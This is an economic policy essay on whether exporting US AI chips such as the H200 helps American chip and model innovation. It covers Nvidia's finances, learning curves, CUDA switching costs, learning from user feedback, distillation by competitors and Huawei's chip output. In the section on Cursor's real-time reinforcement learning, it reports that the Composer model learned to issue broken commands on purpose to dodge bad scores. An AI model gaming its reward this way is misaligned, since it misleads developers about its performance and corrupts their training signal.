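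If Howell is right that the supply chains are separate, H200 exports would not take chips from American buyers, but making them would not help much with Rubin. If the supply chains overlap, more of the learning carries over, but exports also take more chips from American buyers. The case for exporting depends on production lines that are separate enough to have spare capacity and similar enough for the learning to carry over, and it is hard to have much of both.

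There is some evidence that companies apply lessons from one recent chip generation to the next. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that large cloud companies got Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. That probably reflects experience with Blackwell's complicated racks. But these were American companies that would have bought Blackwell regardless of US export policy, and they would have learned less from an older chip like the H200.

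Nvidia's problem with the H200 has been a lack of permitted buyers. The company took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200 stock and purchase obligations it no longer needed, and it has shipped only a fraction of what its licences allow. Selling chips it has already made brings in revenue but adds no production experience.

### Would foreign orders lead suppliers to expand?

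The volume claim is most promising over several years, when foreign orders could lead suppliers to build more factories. Recent history weakens the claim for China, however. Nvidia's supply commitments rose nearly eightfold in a year in which it sold almost no data-centre chips there, though part of the increase may reflect higher prices, and Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of the orders. Kerravala reported that its supply agreements now run to the end of the decade. American and allied demand has been enough to set off a very large expansion, so Chinese orders would add capacity only if they led TSMC and the memory makers to build even faster. Those suppliers probably couldn't do so if they are short of equipment, trained staff or cleanrooms.

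Third countries matter more here, but Nvidia's accounts don't show how much more. Customers headquartered outside the United States provided 38 percent of revenue in the July quarter. That overstates foreign demand because most of it came from Taiwan, where companies assemble servers for buyers all over the world, including American ones. Direct customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China provided 1.3 percent, which understates demand from third countries because many foreign data centres buy through American or Taiwanese suppliers.

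### Nvidia is not short of research money

The second claim is that exports pay for research. Nvidia's accounts for the first half of each of its last two fiscal years (late January to late July) are a fair test, because its sales to Chinese companies fell while its other sales grew.

| | First half, 2025 | First half, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90.8 billion | $177.8 billion | +96% |
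| Revenue from customers headquartered in China | $13.6 billion | $12.4 billion | −9% |
| Research and development | $8.3 billion | $13.4 billion | +62% |
| Share buybacks and dividends | $24.3 billion | $45.3 billion | +87% |

According to the financial statements that Nvidia (2026) published in August, the company returned more than three times as much to shareholders as it spent on research. In the following quarter, to 25 October, revenue reached $115.8 billion and Nvidia returned another $28.1 billion to shareholders. It still had board approval to buy back $227 billion of shares, about eight years of research spending at the July rate.

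Nvidia's research spending fell from 9.1 to 7.5 percent of revenue between the two half-years, so each extra dollar of sales brought well under ten cents of extra research spending. Most of that increase went to computing infrastructure, which rose 120 percent, while pay and benefits rose 30 percent. If Nvidia is limited by how many good engineers it can hire and organise, more foreign revenue won't do much for chip development.

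Nvidia's China revenue figure counts customers by headquarters, so it includes chips that Chinese companies buy for use elsewhere. It also includes gaming and other products. Licensed H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue in the July quarter, or under $0.9 billion. Those sales are also less profitable than others. Each H200 sold to China has to pass through the United States for inspection, where Nvidia pays a 25 percent tariff that it has been unable to pass on to customers. At Nvidia's average margin, the tariff would cut the gross profit on $100 of sales from about $75 to about $50.

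### What the industry forecast

Boston Consulting Group's *How Restrictions to Trade with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (2020) was an influential forecast of the harm from export restrictions. The group estimated that American chip companies would lose 16 percent of their revenue and 8 percentage points of world market share within a few years if the restrictions of the time stayed in place, and 37 percent of revenue and 18 points of share if all sales to Chinese customers were banned. It reasoned that Chinese buyers would switch to other suppliers, and that American companies would have to cut research and investment as their revenue fell.

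In *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually opposes broad controls, uses an invented company to show how export sales help cover fixed costs and research. The company spends $400,000 before making anything, then $10,000 on each unit, and sells each for about $14,500. It breaks even at about 89 units. It loses $62,500 if export controls limit it to 75 units and earns $50,000 if it can sell 100. If it also has to spend 20 percent of revenue on new research, it needs to sell more than 250 units to make a profit.

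The arithmetic is right, and the danger is real for a company near its break-even point, but Nvidia is far above that point. It keeps 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, so in the July quarter it needed about $11 billion of revenue to cover its $8.4 billion of operating expenses, and it took in $96 billion. ITIF also cites McKinsey's estimate that designing a 5-nanometre chip costs $540 million, an amount Nvidia now spends on research every week.

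Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China have almost stopped, which is close to the consulting group's harsher case. Revenue doubled anyway, and losing China has not forced Nvidia to cut research. This doesn't show that the mechanism is wrong, because neither forecast allowed for a boom in demand for AI, and Nvidia would presumably have earned even more with China open. A chipmaker with thin margins and a large share of its sales in China could fare very differently.

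### How fast GPUs improve, and why

Extra research matters only if it speeds up chip improvement. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, or about 62 percent growth a year. Peak speed on the more precise 32-bit numbers doubled every 1.67 years.

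Memory size and bandwidth (how fast data moves between the memory and the processor) improved more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a chip's processor increasingly waits for data. Release prices doubled about every five years. Given the 16-bit and price trends, performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years.

Two years at the measured trend gives a gain of about 2.6 times, far below the 50 times that Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed for Blackwell over Hopper. Del Sozzo and colleagues held the number format fixed and measured only the chip, while Huang's figure covers the whole system, including software and networking. They also found that "Huang's law", a popular estimate of GPU progress, is nearly twice as fast as their trend because it mixes 16-bit results with results in formats as small as 4 bits. Smaller formats do speed up real AI work, but chipmakers can't keep shrinking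 them for long.

Much of the measured progress came from designing chips specifically for AI:

- In 2016 Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic and began using high-bandwidth memory.
- In 2017 it added Tensor Cores, units that multiply small grids of numbers. The first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, where an ordinary core does one.
- From 2020 the Tensor Cores could skip some multiplications by zero.
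- In 2024, with chips near the largest size that lithography machines can print, Blackwell joined two dies in one package.

Nvidia made the 2016 and 2017 changes when it was a much smaller company. Its revenue for the year to January 2017 was $6.9 billion, slightly less than it spent on research in the July 2026 quarter alone. Later steps may have cost more, since progress in most fields gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Even so, Nvidia now spends so much on research that another few billion dollars from exports is unlikely to decide whether the next step happens.

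### What studies of market size imply

A bigger market can still lead a rich company to take on more projects, because more of them become worth doing. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $463 billion, four times Nvidia's latest quarter, and a 75 percent margin. A $540 million chip design would pay for itself if it raised that revenue by 0.16 percent. If opening China added $50 billion a year, which VectorShift reports as Huang's estimate of the market there, the design would need to raise revenue by only 0.14 percent. Of designs at that cost, only those expected to raise revenue by between 0.14 and 0.16 percent would go ahead because of China.

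Economists have measured this incentive mostly in medicines, where population ageing changes the number of likely patients independently of research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, found that a 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 percent more new drugs of that type in the United States. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much smaller response. Each 1 percent increase in expected revenue led to 0.23 percent more new drugs, or about one more drug for every additional $2.5 billion.

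The first estimate is implausibly high for a single chipmaker. At a response of 4, the doubling of Nvidia's revenue in the past year would mean 16 times as much innovation. The estimate also counts new drugs from companies entering the market, and very few companies can enter the market for leading AI chips. The estimate by Dubois and colleagues is a better starting point, though Nvidia's accounts suggest a higher response. Nvidia's research spending rose 62 percent when its revenue rose 96 percent, a response of about 0.7. The industry forecasts assumed a response of roughly 1, in which innovation grows in proportion to revenue.

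If the response is ε, then

rate of improvement with exports = rate without exports × (revenue with exports ÷ revenue without)^ε

Applying this to the 1.43-year doubling time gives the effect on chip performance after three years. The table shows two cases. In one, sales to China add $50 billion a year, or 11 percent, to Nvidia's revenue. In the other, Nvidia loses a fifth of its revenue because it can no longer sell to third countries. The fifth is an illustration, since Nvidia's accounts don't give the true share.

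| Response of innovation to revenue (ε) | China adds 11% to revenue | Third-country loss of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (drug study) | +4%, or about 4 weeks of progress | −7%, or about 8 weeks |
| 0.7 (Nvidia's own research spending) | +11%, or about 12 weeks | −19%, or about 23 weeks |
| 1 (proportional) | +17%, or about 17 weeks | −25%, or about 31 weeks |

The most plausible figures are towards the top of the table. The calculation attributes all progress to Nvidia's research, although TSMC and the memory makers contribute some of it and sell to many other customers. It also ignores the tariff on H200 sales and assumes that sales to China would not displace any others. But the effects of a sustained loss of third-country markets would build up over more than three years and could set Nvidia back by more than a few weeks. The research argument is therefore a fairly good reason not to cut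 off most of the world, but a weak reason to sell to China.

Timing further weakens the case for exporting first. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, in *The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation*, studied French exporters whose foreign markets grew or shrank for reasons outside their control. Companies whose markets grew took out more patents, and the most productive companies accounted for the increase. Nvidia is surely one of the most productive, which favours exporting. But the patents came two to five years after the markets grew. Kerravala reported that Nvidia has set its product plans through Feynman, the generation due in 2028, so extra sales in 2027 would mostly influence chips that arrive around 2029 or later.

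Supporters also say that exports keep rivals weak, so the effect of competition on innovation matters. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modelled the market for PC processors and found that a rival had only a small effect on the pace of innovation. They estimated that quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster without AMD, while higher prices would have cost consumers $12 billion a year. Intel competed mainly with its own old chips, because people upgrade only when new ones are clearly better. Nvidia's customers also own large stocks of its older GPUs, which gives it a strong reason to keep improving with or without the Chinese market.

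### What CUDA is and what it costs to leave

The third claim is about developers. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA (Compute Unified Device Architecture), includes a way of writing programs for the chip, a compiler that translates them, and libraries of ready-made code for common tasks, such as CuDNN for neural networks. Most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves. They use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries.

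For those developers, moving to another chip can be fairly easy if the framework supports it. It is harder for a company that has written its own kernels, the small programs that run directly on the GPU, because engineers have to rewrite them. They then have to adjust the model to a different amount of memory and different connections between chips, and check that it still gives the same results. The rewritten code may run slowly until they have tuned it, which can take months.

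The costs of switching chips are largely one-time, while the savings from a cheaper chip grow with the amount a company buys. If switching costs $20 million in engineering time and the rival chip is 10 percent cheaper for the same work, a company that spends more than $200 million on chips saves money overall. One that spends $5 million would save only $500,000 on chips, far less than the cost of switching. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold. AI tools that write software should lower the cost of switching over time, which would make small companies less locked in as well.

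The evidence from 2026 is consistent with Nvidia having a strong hold on developers but doesn't measure it. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD and Intel GPUs had narrowed the performance gap, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies doubled in the year to July, even though several of them design their own AI chips. Kerravala thinks Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, and was never the chips themselves. But buyers take whatever they can get in a shortage, so Nvidia's high sales and 75 percent margin probably reflect scarcity and better chips as well as CUDA.

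Nvidia acts as if developers might leave. It warned investors in August that demand could fall if popular open models run mainly on competitors' platforms, and it has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers share such models. Huang's argument about where Chinese models run best therefore reflects a real concern for Nvidia's business. The United States benefits less when Chinese developers build for CUDA, because other Chinese developers can also use the code and methods they publish.

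Export policy also has less effect on who learns CUDA than the argument implies. CUDA runs on Nvidia's gaming and workstation GPUs as well as its data-centre chips, so a student in Lagos or São Paulo can learn it even if no H200s are exported. Selling large AI chips matters more for the companies that run models at scale. In third countries, most of these companies have budgets too small to make switching attractive, so they are likely to stay with Nvidia as long as they can buy or rent its chips. CNAS argued that China's largest AI companies are much better able to switch.

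## Whether more users make AI models better

Exports could also improve American AI models through usage feedback. Companies that rely on this feedback describe a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improve the model again. The loop exists, but the evidence suggests that it improves leading models only modestly and that selling chips abroad contributes little to it.

### How a model learns from its users

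One of the clearest public accounts comes from Cursor, an American coding tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain how the company retrains its Composer model on live use. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Collecting.** The software records how users respond to the current version, for example whether they keep an edit or send an annoyed follow-up. One cycle gathers billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.
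2. **Filtering.** Engineers decide which interactions to learn from and discard the rest.
3. **Scoring.** The system converts users' reactions into rewards. Chatbot developers often do this by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training a second model to predict their choices.
4. **Retraining.** The training program adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
5. **Testing and releasing.** Cursor runs the new version on its benchmarks and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.

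A cycle takes about five hours. Speed helps because people's reactions to an old version are a poor guide to the current one.

In live tests on Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13 percent less often, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. These gains are useful for a product but small compared with the difference between model generations.

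The rewards can also encourage the wrong behavior. Cursor's engineers at first discarded attempts in which Composer issued a broken command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. More users would not have fixed either problem, because engineers had to notice them and change the scoring.

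Cursor gets most of Composer's ability from sources other than its users. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, trained it further on a large amount of code, and then ran reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. Cursor attributed the next version's improvement to larger-scale training, better simulated tasks and new learning methods (Chowdhry, *Cursor*, 2026).

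Usage still helped, because Cursor chose the mix of simulated tasks to match what customers most often do. A company needs some customers to learn that, but probably not hundreds of millions. Jackson and colleagues find the user the hardest part to simulate, so live data should help most there.

### What search engines gained from more data

Search engines have learned from their users for much longer than AI models have. Each click on a result gives the engine evidence about which pages answer which queries. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues tested how much this evidence helps in an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine (*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, 2025).

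Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied how much of its data on past searches the algorithm could use, from all of it down to 0.1 percent. Two research assistants and more than 500 paid raters then scored results for 493 queries without knowing where the results came from.

| Queries, by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of traffic | Did more data keep improving results? |
|---|---|---|---|
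| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Little beyond a fifth of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Little beyond a fifth |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Little beyond a fifth |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes, at every level tested |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes, at every level tested |

Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's on popular queries but much worse on rare ones, which made up 74 percent of traffic. So a small company can have plenty of data for common requests and still have too little for rare ones.

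A shortage of user data matters less to a company that is already large. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's internal logs to estimate how Bing's results improve as it serves more searches. They found that the click-through rate, the share of searches on which people click a result, rises with the logarithm of the number of searches, so each doubling of the data raises it by the same amount. They predicted that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

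Suppose Google has eight times as much data as Bing, roughly the ratio of their shares in the American desktop market. That is three doublings, so each one adds about 0.43 percentage points:

| Bing's data | Predicted click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Current amount | 23.5% |
| 10% more | 23.56% |
| 25% more | 23.64% |
| Twice as much | 23.9% |
| Eight times as much | 24.8% |

An export drive that increased a large developer's usage data by a tenth would fall in the second row. Allcott and colleagues call this part of their study more speculative than the rest, and a chatbot differs from a search engine in many ways. But other data businesses show the same flattening. Klein and colleagues report that Patrick Bajari and co-authors found Amazon's forecasts became more accurate as the company's records covered more time, with diminishing returns.

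Allcott and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 2,354 internet users. When they secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, its market share fell by 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. When they paid Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those chose to keep using it afterwards. Familiarity seems to explain more of Google's share than better data does. American AI companies could likewise keep foreign customers by reaching them first, even if those customers' data never improved the models.

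### When data protects a leader

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish two ways of learning from data. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for everyone. In within-user learning, it improves the product only for that customer, as when a chatbot remembers someone's preferences. Within-user learning gives the customer a reason to stay, but the export-first claim depends on across-user learning, because only that improves the model for everyone.

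In their model, a leader's advantage depends on the shape of the learning curve and on how much data each company starts with. If the curve flattens early, a challenger needs only enough data to reach the flat part. Cliqz reached it for popular queries but never for rare ones.

Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller describe a market in which user data protects the leader. If the data makes innovation cheaper, a leader can copy a smaller competitor's improvement at lower cost and regain its position. Investors who foresee this won't back the competitor. But the theory also predicts that the leader will then innovate less, because nobody is threatening it. An export policy that won the whole world market for American models could therefore give their developers more data but less incentive to use it to improve the models.

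### An experiment with chatbot data

Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows people two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Developers receive data from the comparisons that include their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of this data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7 percent.

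To measure how much the Arena data helped, they trained a small language model three times, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each version with a small Llama model from Meta on difficult Arena questions, using a version of GPT-4o as the judge, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
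|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve the model's general knowledge. Raising the Arena share of the training data from 0 to 30% added 19 points to the win rate, while raising it from 30% to 70% added only 7. Over 1,300 training steps of 128 examples each, a 30% share is about 50,000 Arena examples, which a company with a few million users could collect quickly.

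Part of the gain probably came from familiarity with the questions. Of the prompts submitted in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word the next month. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and had complained to its organisers, so they had an interest in showing that access to the data is valuable. The flat MMLU scores are easier to trust because they did not serve that interest.

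This experiment suggests that usage feedback mainly teaches a model what its users ask for and which answers they like. Foreign users could still contribute data that American users don't. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent of the Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. Such data should help most with languages and local subjects that a model handles badly, much as extra data helped Cliqz with rare searches. That would make American models more useful abroad, which is a good commercial reason to seek foreign users. It is less clear that foreign data would make the models better at science, programming or AI research.

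The Arena's foreign prompts also arrived without any help from chip exports. Russian-language prompts rose from 1 percent to 15.7 percent of the total by December 2024, a period in which Washington barred sales of advanced chips to Russia. (Some of these users presumably live elsewhere.)

### Strong models from companies with few users

Companies with few users have built strong models, which suggests that usage feedback isn't essential. DeepSeek is the best-known example. Its app topped download charts around the world only after it released the model that made it famous. Moonshot has far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, yet Cursor chose its model after testing candidates for coding knowledge and other abilities.

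Meta's experience supports the same conclusion. It tested 27 private versions of its models on the Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025, so it had unusually good access to comparison data. That September, according to AI Frontiers, Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most popular family of open models. Popularity is a rough measure of quality, but plentiful feedback didn't keep Meta in the lead.

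These cases show that a developer can do without a huge user base, though having one may still help. DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have learned indirectly from other companies' users, by training on the outputs of models that those users had helped to improve.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

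Kaplan was comparing algorithms with computing power, though, and estimates of algorithmic progress often include any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Better training data, some of it from users, could account for part of that improvement. Kaplan's stronger evidence is the trend he published in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the reinforcement learning stage. Loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers apply most user feedback during reinforcement learning, so users' ratings can explain little of the decline.

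### Revenue from users buys compute

Users also pay, and developers can spend the money on compute. This may well matter more than learning from users' data, and customers contribute just as much to it if the developer never sees their conversations. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he credits algorithms with most of the recent gains.

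Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a way to estimate the effect. The formula, which comes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If foreign customers add 10 percent to a developer's research compute and its labour stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.1^0.45, or about 4 percent. Losing a third of its research compute because it could no longer sell abroad would slow progress by about 17 percent. The exponents are rough guesses. The speedup lasts as long as the extra compute does, while 10 percent more usage data gives roughly a one-time improvement.

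Two things reduce the benefit of having more users. Developers also raise money from investors, so their research compute doesn't closely track sales. And serving foreign customers uses chips, so during a shortage, a developer with more users may have less compute left for experiments until it can buy or rent more.

This is a reasonable argument for selling American AI services in third countries. It doesn't support selling chips to China, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, and chip revenue would go to Nvidia, which already has more money than it spends on research.

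### Whether chip sales bring users

Chip buyers can run any model, and AI Frontiers reports that many companies and governments prefer open ones, which they can adapt and run privately. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and many of their users are Western companies running them on American chips. Cursor, for example, started from Moonshot's model and trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's B300s.

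In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) traced the spread of Chinese open models and found that American and Chinese researchers refer to them at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies also use them, though they refer to American models somewhat more often.

American patents rarely mention Qwen or DeepSeek but often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude. Jin and colleagues think companies may be reluctant to disclose Chinese models in legal documents. Another possible explanation is that businesses use the Chinese models less than researchers do. Mentions and downloads are poor measures of how much work a model does, so the commercial share of Chinese models on American chips is uncertain.

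A company that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own Nvidia chips normally sends no usage data to Alibaba or to American developers. Alibaba can still benefit when outsiders publish improved versions, which American developers can also study. Jin and colleagues found that the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size, with the largest gains for small models.

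American developers can gather usage data without exporting any hardware, since someone in Jakarta can use a model that runs in Virginia. Local data centres matter mainly where data laws or slow connections rule this out. But the full-stack packages are mostly meant for governments and businesses, and AI developers generally promise these customers that they won't train on their data. A package may therefore produce very little feedback even if it brings in a lot of revenue.

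Selling chips to China could strengthen the feedback loop for Chinese developers, who are short of compute and could use more chips to serve more people and learn from them. If improvement follows the logarithmic pattern found at Bing, the smaller competitor gains more from the same increase in users, as with Huawei's learning curve. A million extra users would help a developer with 10 million users about 95 times as much as one with a billion.

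### Copying models through their outputs

Wider access to American models may also help competitors copy them. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can pick up much of the behaviour that the original developer paid to create, including behaviour shaped by user feedback, without access to the original's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned).

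Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) assume in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies distil from American models. They argue that slowing American development would also slow China, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from.

Distillation needs little access. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 at an illustrative price of $25 per million. A Chinese developer could spread that across a few hundred accounts opened through intermediaries in other countries. Selling American AI services in more third countries would make such accounts somewhat harder to spot, but a company determined to distil can probably do it already. Restricting who can use the best models would protect them better than limiting the number of countries served, but American developers would lose revenue and feedback from the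 customers shut out.

Followers seem to catch up quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a quick analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimated that the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. An earlier study, which covered only pretraining from 2012 to 2023, put the factor at about 3. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach today would take about 3 × 10^25 a year from now at the older rate, but only 2 to 6 × 10^24 at the newer one. Distillation and published research are possible reasons for the faster rate. Another is that developers tune models for popular benchmarks, which would make followers look closer than they are.

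If distillation explains much of the catching up, any improvement that American developers get from foreign users will reach Chinese developers within a year or so. They would still need compute to train on the copied answers and to run the finished model for customers, so selling them chips would make distillation more useful to them.

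## Whether restriction speeds up China's chip industry

The volume argument is stronger for Huawei than for Nvidia, because Huawei has made far fewer AI chips. An American export ban could lead customers to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia. Economists developed a theory of this kind of protection in the 1980s and used memory chips as one of their main test cases.

### Protecting a home market

In Paul Krugman's 1984 model, two companies in different countries sell in each other's markets, and each one's costs fall as it makes more. If one government shuts the foreign company out, the protected company sells more at home and its costs fall, while its competitor loses sales and its costs rise. The protected company can then win customers in markets where it has no protection. The result also holds when costs fall through research or a learning curve. An American export ban that shuts Nvidia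 out of China gives Huawei much the same protection as a Chinese import ban would.

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, applied the theory to the 16K memory chip, the first chip Japan exported on a large scale. American companies supplied 72 percent of the market outside the United States and Japan but only 13 percent of Japan's. They complained that Japan's big electronics companies, which both made and bought chips, favoured each other.

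In the model, each company decides how much capacity to build and then runs batches of chips at a steady rate. Yield improves with practice:

working chips per batch = (batches made so far)^0.39

The 0.39 comes from a learning curve with a steepness, b, of 0.28. Irwin and Klenow reported this b as a 28 percent learning rate, but it gives a rate of 18 percent.

Baldwin and Krugman calculated that a hidden barrier equal to a 26 percent tariff would explain the low American share of the Japanese market. They then removed the barrier and ran the model again.

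| | With the barrier | Free trade |
|---|---|---|
| American companies making the chip | 6 | 7 |
| Japanese companies making the chip | 3 | 0 |
| Average price in the United States | $1.47 | $1.30 |
| Average price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 |

Without protection, no Japanese company would have entered the market. Protection still left Japan about 5 percent worse off in this market, because chip buyers paid more and Japanese chipmakers earned no extra profit to make up for it.

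Baldwin and Krugman called their study preliminary. To explain why nine companies could survive, they had to assume that the companies competed much less fiercely than standard theory predicts. They also acknowledged that the results would be much less striking if costs had fallen more with time than with output. Later research suggests that outside progress explains a good part of most learning curves.

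Japan's case also differs from Huawei's. The American companies' costs were only about 6 percent lower than the Japanese companies' would have been at the same output, so a little extra volume could change who won. Huawei is much further behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, assuming the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. At a 20 percent learning rate, Huawei would need about 45 times its present cumulative output to close that gap, even if Nvidia stopped improving. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some kinds of work. Companies in the model can also build as much capacity as they like, which Huawei cannot.

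Later evidence supports Krugman's mechanism but shows that other effects can outweigh it. Breinlich and co-authors, writing for VoxEU, studied the United States' decision to permanently give China normal tariff rates in 2001. Export growth fell most in the American industries most exposed to the new competition, as the theory predicts. But American companies also got cheaper parts, and foreign demand grew. On balance, they estimate that US exports rose by 3.6 percent relative to GDP. American export controls also have opposing effects on Huawei, because the ban on AI chips protects it from competition while the controls on memory and chipmaking tools make its inputs scarcer.

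### Who supplies China's AI chips

Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, or 34 percent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. The figures come from the market-research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent in a year, while Huawei's nearly doubled. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, led by Alibaba's T-Head, together had 19 percent.

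Jensen Huang had said by May that Nvidia's share was zero, but he and IDC were probably measuring different things. Huang was talking about sales of advanced chips, and Nvidia's current forecast also assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer. IDC counted all the AI chips Nvidia shipped over six months, which probably include weaker models that Washington still allows and may include chips that arrived through third parties. Nvidia's accounts are compatible with IDC's larger figure. Its $12.4 billion of revenue from Chinese customers in almost the same half-year would pay for 678,000 chips at up to $18,000 each, although some of that money was for gaming chips and chips used outside China.

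Other estimates vary widely.

| Source | Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the export controls | 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein forecast | All of 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported the estimates from Bernstein, a brokerage firm. Bernstein's forecast is hard to reconcile with IDC's count. For 678,000 chips to be 8 percent of a year's market, companies would have to ship about 8.5 million, more than four times the first-half total. Huawei's Eric Xu has also said that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though Huawei admitted that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. IDC's numbers seem the best available. They show that Nvidia's half-yearly shipments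 fell by about 530,000 chips while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei has not simply taken over Nvidia's customers.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's totals are 4.5 million and 5.9 million. Measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100), Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

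Huawei has still done better than many analysts expected. In December 2025, McGuire assumed a deliberately high figure of 800,000 chips for that year, double the highest public estimates. Supporters of exporting can fairly cite Huawei's performance as growth under restriction.

Much of that growth relied on foreign parts, though. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor dies made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's production figures imply that Huawei needed about 2.4 million dies, not counting those lost in packaging, for all the 910-series chips it made from late 2024 through 2026. TSMC could therefore have supplied almost all of them, in which case SMIC, the Chinese foundry that now makes Huawei's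 dies, got almost no practice from those chips.

SMIC's yields are also poor. IFP cited estimates in October 2025 that only 5 to 20 percent of Ascend chips worked, compared with a likely 60 to 80 percent for Nvidia's Blackwell. Huawei has since made its dies smaller, which makes each one less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of the small phone chips made on a process work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. The same defect rate would give yields of about 18 percent for the 910C's dies, at 665 square millimetres, and 35 percent for the new Ascend 950's, at 400. Huawei could therefore have doubled its yield through a design change, without any improvement in manufacturing. A researcher who compared yield with cumulative output would mistake that gain for learning.

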